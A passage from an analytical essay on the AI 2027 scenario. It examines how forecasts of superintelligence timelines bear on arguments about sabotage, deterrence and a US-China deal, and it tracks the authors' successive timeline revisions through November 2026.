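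If the forecasts are right, there may be too little time to negotiate an agreement. Deogin has some sympathy with this objection, but replies that governments negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year and that a temporary pause would give them more time. The plan failed, so it shows only that governments can negotiate quickly. For Katzke and Futerman, an early date would not change the dangers, but it would give inspectors less time to build trust. The resilience and reassurance Mueller proposes would also come too late, leaving mostly threats to rely on.

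An early date for superintelligence strengthens the case for sabotage most. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. If superintelligence is two years away, nobody can bury the computers in time, so they will remain exposed to sabotage.

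A distant date favors restraint only in part, however. Rendall and colleagues mostly avoid relying on 2027 and cite a survey of 2,778 experts who gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. But they expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. At that point, inspectors and saboteurs would no longer know which buildings to watch.

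A fast intelligence explosion strengthens the case that racing is dangerous, because developers would have less time to check whether their control methods still worked. It also weakens the threat of sabotage. If AI research sped up tenfold and a rival needed three months to notice, decide and attack, the project would by then have made progress that used to take two and a half years. Aschenbrenner's lead of months would be most valuable in this case, and a pause for safety would be hardest to justify to a president who thought the rival was close behind.

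One proposal by Rendall and colleagues depends much less on the date. They want countries to share what they learn about controlling AI, even with rivals, since no government gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system reliably obedient could also make it a better weapon, whereas a permissive action link doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

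## How the scenario authors replied and what they revised

Since publishing *AI 2027*, its authors have moved their dates for AI several times, first later and then earlier. By November 2026 they again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. They based these changes on coding tests, surveys of programmers, company revenue and estimates of the speed of AI research. Fearon, Scharre and Lindsay mostly object to claims about what happens once the AI exists, so their objections would barely change those dates. The authors discuss weapons, factories and war mainly in interviews and essays, where they explain the scenario more than they revise it.

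### Why both endings have a deal

Less than two weeks after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed it with Kevin Frazier of Lawfare in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues 2025). Kokotajlo said that in both endings, the president and the leading company put an army of superintelligent AIs to work in the military and the economy in 2028. They build "all sorts of new weapons" and new factories to beat China, while China does much the same.

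Both endings of AI 2027 include a deal between the United States and China. Kokotajlo said events could very easily have led to war instead. He didn't explain why the authors chose a deal, and Frazier didn't ask. The peaceful outcome therefore can't be read as a forecast that nuclear deterrence will hold.

In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland said the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as timing, misaligned AI and government involvement, and then added details that were each improbable. He also described a problem with this approach. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the most likely event will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in five years is about 84 percent (1 − 0.97⁶⁰). He thinks the team probably included too few such events.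 The same problem could keep a war out of the story even if the team thought one fairly likely.

The AI 2027 team found geopolitics the hardest part of the slowdown ending. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a version in which people had much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. He told Frazier and colleagues that the team had sent a document about US-China relations to people with some expertise. Former officials had also played the US government in some of the team's tabletop exercises. Many of the people who commented on the drafts had technical backgrounds, so the military parts probably got less expert scrutiny than the technical ones.

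Frazier raised a criticism from Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who had said that AI 2027 did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. Kokotajlo asked in reply whether anyone could point to anything remotely as good, and offered prizes for the best objections and alternative scenarios. Farhadi was criticizing the claims about AI rather than those about war, and the main military critics had not yet published their objections.

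### Alexander on a three-month lead

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander comes closer to giving a reason for the deal. He presents the post's views as his own and not necessarily the team's.

Alexander thinks superintelligence would be decisive in the same sense as nuclear weapons. If America is about to get nuclear weapons and Russia isn't, Russia can give in or try something desperate to destroy the American program. If America already has them and Russia will have them next year, America can attack now or accept a long cold war. Similarly, a country that was going to get superintelligence three months after its rival would have to choose between defeat and something dramatic, perhaps missile strikes on data centers. In the best case, fear of that choice would push both countries toward an agreement.

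This is much the same argument as Katzke and Futerman's, and it has the same gap. Russia has no nuclear weapons in Alexander's example, but China has hundreds. The comparison assumes that superintelligence could neutralize them, which Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute. The real American nuclear monopoly also did not win every contest. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, a year before testing its own bomb.

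Alexander also expects hacking to be the first AI skill to alarm governments, because AI is improving quickly at coding and hacking doesn't require a laboratory. He thinks that once AI masters cyberwarfare, it will be harder to persuade anyone to pause AI, since nobody will want to let China's automated hackers get ahead.

### Willow Run and the delay between invention and use

The authors have considered institutional delay but give it far less weight than Scharre does. Alexander describes a skeptic who expects AI companies' shortage of computing power to slow AI, and factories and regulations to slow everything else. If both bottlenecks matter, AI and the economy improve together gradually over decades.

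Astral Codex Ten answers that the intelligence explosion happens inside data centers, where building permits don't matter. Smarter AI researchers get more out of the same chips, and the authors' survey of human researchers suggested that AI helpers would speed up their work somewhat even without more computing power. Superintelligences meet the ordinary world only afterwards, when they are far better than people at getting around its obstacles.

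They would still need money, government support and factories. Alexander expects investors to supply the money. For the factories, he notes that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. Governments could set aside land, even desert, and exempt it from the usual rules.

Fear of China is supposed to win the government's support. Alexander imagines one country growing by 50 percent a year and a more hesitant one by 25 percent, and calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide". Lifland argued more bluntly on AXRP that if one country doesn't put AIs in charge of an industrial explosion, another will, and will wreck the first country.

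The growth rates are less dramatic than the phrase suggests. If two equal economies grew at those rates, the slower one would be 17 percent smaller after one year and 60 percent smaller after five. The gap would take nearly 13 years to become tenfold, and even then the richer country would have to deal with the poorer one's nuclear weapons. The argument explains why a government might want to hurry without showing that it could.

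Alexander cites Willow Run, the bomber plant that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War, as a precedent for rapid industrial production. Three years after the request, the plant was producing a bomber an hour. He credits nearly unlimited money, strong government support, talented managers and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. *AI 2027* assumes that if people could do this in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander says he is skeptical of this assumption, but that his colleagues have researched the question and he can object only on vague grounds.

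Alexander's doubt seems justified. Ford was making the B-24, which another company had already designed and flown, so Willow Run mainly shows how fast a country can produce a weapon it already has. Of the stages in Scharre's account, it covers production and funding but offers little evidence about testing a new kind of weapon, training people to use it or changing tactics. Alexander had expressed this doubt before Scharre and Fearon objected, so he wasn't conceding anything to them.

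### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains so many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what had happened. They scored the pace of progress on each measure, with 1 meaning as fast as the scenario predicted. Taken together, the measures progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

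Progress on some measures was well behind the scenario. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

The most important measure was the "time horizon" estimated by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a given reliability. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon was growing about on schedule (1.04 times as fast) compared with a typical run of the authors' own model, but about a third slower (0.66 times as fast) than on their originally published graph, which contained an error.

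By August, AI Futures Project estimated that events overall were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. In the mid-2026 section of *AI 2027*, "China Wakes Up", Beijing merges its AI projects and gathers its chips at one site. AI Futures Project judged that this had not happened, though it acknowledged that its forecasters aren't China experts. It thought the story's figure of 12 percent for China's share of the world's computing power still looked reasonable. It doubted that the leading American companies were as secure as OpenBrain is at that point in the story, because they couldn't yet protect themselves against AI agents.

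The wrong prediction about China matters more to the military story than a missed benchmark, because in the scenario the Chinese project leads to the theft of Agent-2, retaliatory American cyberattacks and the movement of forces around Taiwan. AI progress could stay on schedule even if those events began late or never happened.

The grades measure software, revenue and computing power, so they don't show whether the scenario's military events would be delayed by the same proportion. If car factories and armies also moved at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, robot production would reach a million a month in early 2030 instead of late 2028.

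### The dates, milestone by milestone

Headlines about these forecasts often confuse different milestones. The authors have used four main ones since 2025:

- **Superhuman coder.** The scenario's first milestone, a faster and cheaper equal of the best human programmers.
- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder.
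- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** It is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors also call this AGI.

The table gives medians unless otherwise noted. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and it can be later than the most likely year.

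| Milestone | Forecast made | Forecaster | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Early 2024 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | AI mainly lacked training on long tasks |
| Intelligence explosion | April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 (most likely year still 2027) | Median moved back while the team was writing |
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Early 2028 | Fast progress on tests with long coding tasks |
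| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 | Model gave December 2028; he allowed for unknown errors |
| Automated Coder | Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | New model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| Automated Coder | Around January 2026 | Lifland | Early 2032 | Same new model, plus his own allowance for delay |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Time horizons growing faster; Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him |
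| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | Three methods gave similar dates; scenario about 75% on pace |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | Lifland | January 2030 | New methods, with allowances for model errors and scarce data |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | Halstead | January 2029 | His first forecast in the series |
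| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | The August model |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | All the forecasters | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | Lifland | About 2031 | METR's time horizons; a year earlier he had said mid-2030s |
| TED-AI | July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence of AI slowing programmers down |
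| TED-AI | November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | About 1.5 years sooner than in January | Same evidence as for the Automated Coder |
| TED-AI | November 2026 | All the forecasters | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Mainly METR's estimate |

Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028 when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept the earlier date partly because moving the events by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, Lifland told AXRP. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining the difference between their most likely year and their medians.

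### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the timeline back the most, putting full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. Much of the difference came from one assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. If partial automation helps less, the feedback loop starts more slowly.

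Newspapers reported this as a retreat. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the authors' timelines, already later than 2027 at the start, were now "a bit longer still". The authors had changed their forecast because of a better model of AI research, not because of anything to do with weapons or armies.

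Three months later the forecast dates moved earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR had revised its test and time horizons had kept growing fast with new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After trying Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the length of the tasks he assumed an Automated Coder would need to complete, from three years of a person's work to one.

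As that change shows, time horizons are hard to turn into a date. Lifland told AXRP that people disagree wildly about how long the horizon must be for full automation, and that nobody knows the shape of the curve. He expects each doubling to come faster than the last, because an AI that was better than people at every task would in effect have an infinite horizon. He gave this possibility a 45 percent chance in his original model and later raised it to about 90 percent.

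In August, therefore, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it also allows growth to speed up.

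The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on a METR experiment, was 1.04, which would push the date back to spring 2030. He was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates, but this is weaker support than it sounds because he chose the numbers for each, and the authors acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

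They also clarified whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary material had implied that the dates did, but the authors had given this little thought, and some had assumed no slowdown. The dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate pause would delay the milestones without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

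### The November 2026 update

The largest change came less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this speedup less than a 4 percent chance.

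They tried several simple extrapolations. Most put a Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027, and one put it in mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the new estimate for November, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May. They called their attempts to explain why the model had been wrong highly preliminary.

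The case for 2027 depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

Automating AI research is also not the same as building AI that beats experts at everything. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's findings, which Tadepalli had largely confirmed in an earlier post, are evidence only about automated research. People who expect superintelligence later often think that AI will need data from other fields, which take time to collect, and METR's report can't settle whether they are right. The point applies especially to war, where, as Lindsay argues, good data are scarce and the enemy tries to spoil them.

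Later in November, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research in 2027 was slightly more likely than not (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20 percent. Erdil doubts that better software alone can sustain the feedback loop for long on a fixed stock of chips.

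The authors now also recommend a policy, something *AI 2027* deliberately avoided doing. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, followed by an international agreement. They warn that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a treaty. The authors' policy position is now much closer to Katzke and Futerman's than to Aschenbrenner's.

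### What happened to the military claims

Neither the April nor the August update cites a defense critic, and the reasons in the November update's summary all come from AI research. A post about when AI will automate coding doesn't need to discuss submarines or procurement, so the omission doesn't show whether the authors accept the critics' arguments or have an answer to them.

The April and August updates don't change the scenario's weapons or give new dates for insect-sized drones, better interceptors or undersea systems for hunting submarines. They also don't revisit whether second-strike forces would survive. *AI 2027* never showed deterrence failing, so it had less to revise than *Situational Awareness* would.

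The few revisions that bear on factories mostly point toward faster progress. The August model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland shortened his estimate of the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence to allow for this and for automation of the wider economy. Brendan Halstead put random upper limits on that time for similar reasons. But he also gave a 25 percent weight to a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and TED-AI, in case AI research contains slow steps that the model misses. His reasoning resembles Scharre's argument about armies.

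The authors have also put less work into predicting AI's physical effects than into predicting when AI will reach particular capabilities. When a reader of the forum copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked how long superintelligence would take to cure diseases and solve other real-world problems, someone who appears to be one of the authors replied that they had put much less effort into such predictions because fewer decisions depended on them. But more of a general's or defense minister's decisions depend on when a robot army could exist than on when a company could dismiss its programmers.

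New evidence came in on only one military claim, the size of the lead. *AI 2027* put China's best models about six months behind in mid-2026, and an update from AI Futures Project found a gap of about seven months on Epoch's index. The forum copy of that update gives four months, but adds that the index may understate the gap because no Chinese model then seemed to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Alexander had expected the leading companies to stay a year or two ahead of models that anyone can download. That looks too long if the Modern War Institute's figure of three months is right.

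These figures measure how far ahead the United States is, but not how far ahead it would have to be to win a war, and the authors have not proposed a number for that. Faster research would put more progress into each month of lead. If progress has doubled in speed, a seven-month lead contains about 14 months of progress at the old rate. That supports Aschenbrenner's suggestion that months could be enough, but only if the leading country can turn the progress into weapons before its rival steals or copies it. One of the August changes weakens his case, because the model now includes the time needed to retrain an AI after each software improvement. This makes a very sudden intelligence explosion less likely, and his shortest decisive lead depends on a sudden one.

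Aschenbrenner had no part in any of these updates, so they don't show whether he still holds his military views. They do bear on the AGI date he started from. In January 2026 *AI 2027* considered that date much too early, but by November it gave the date roughly an even chance.
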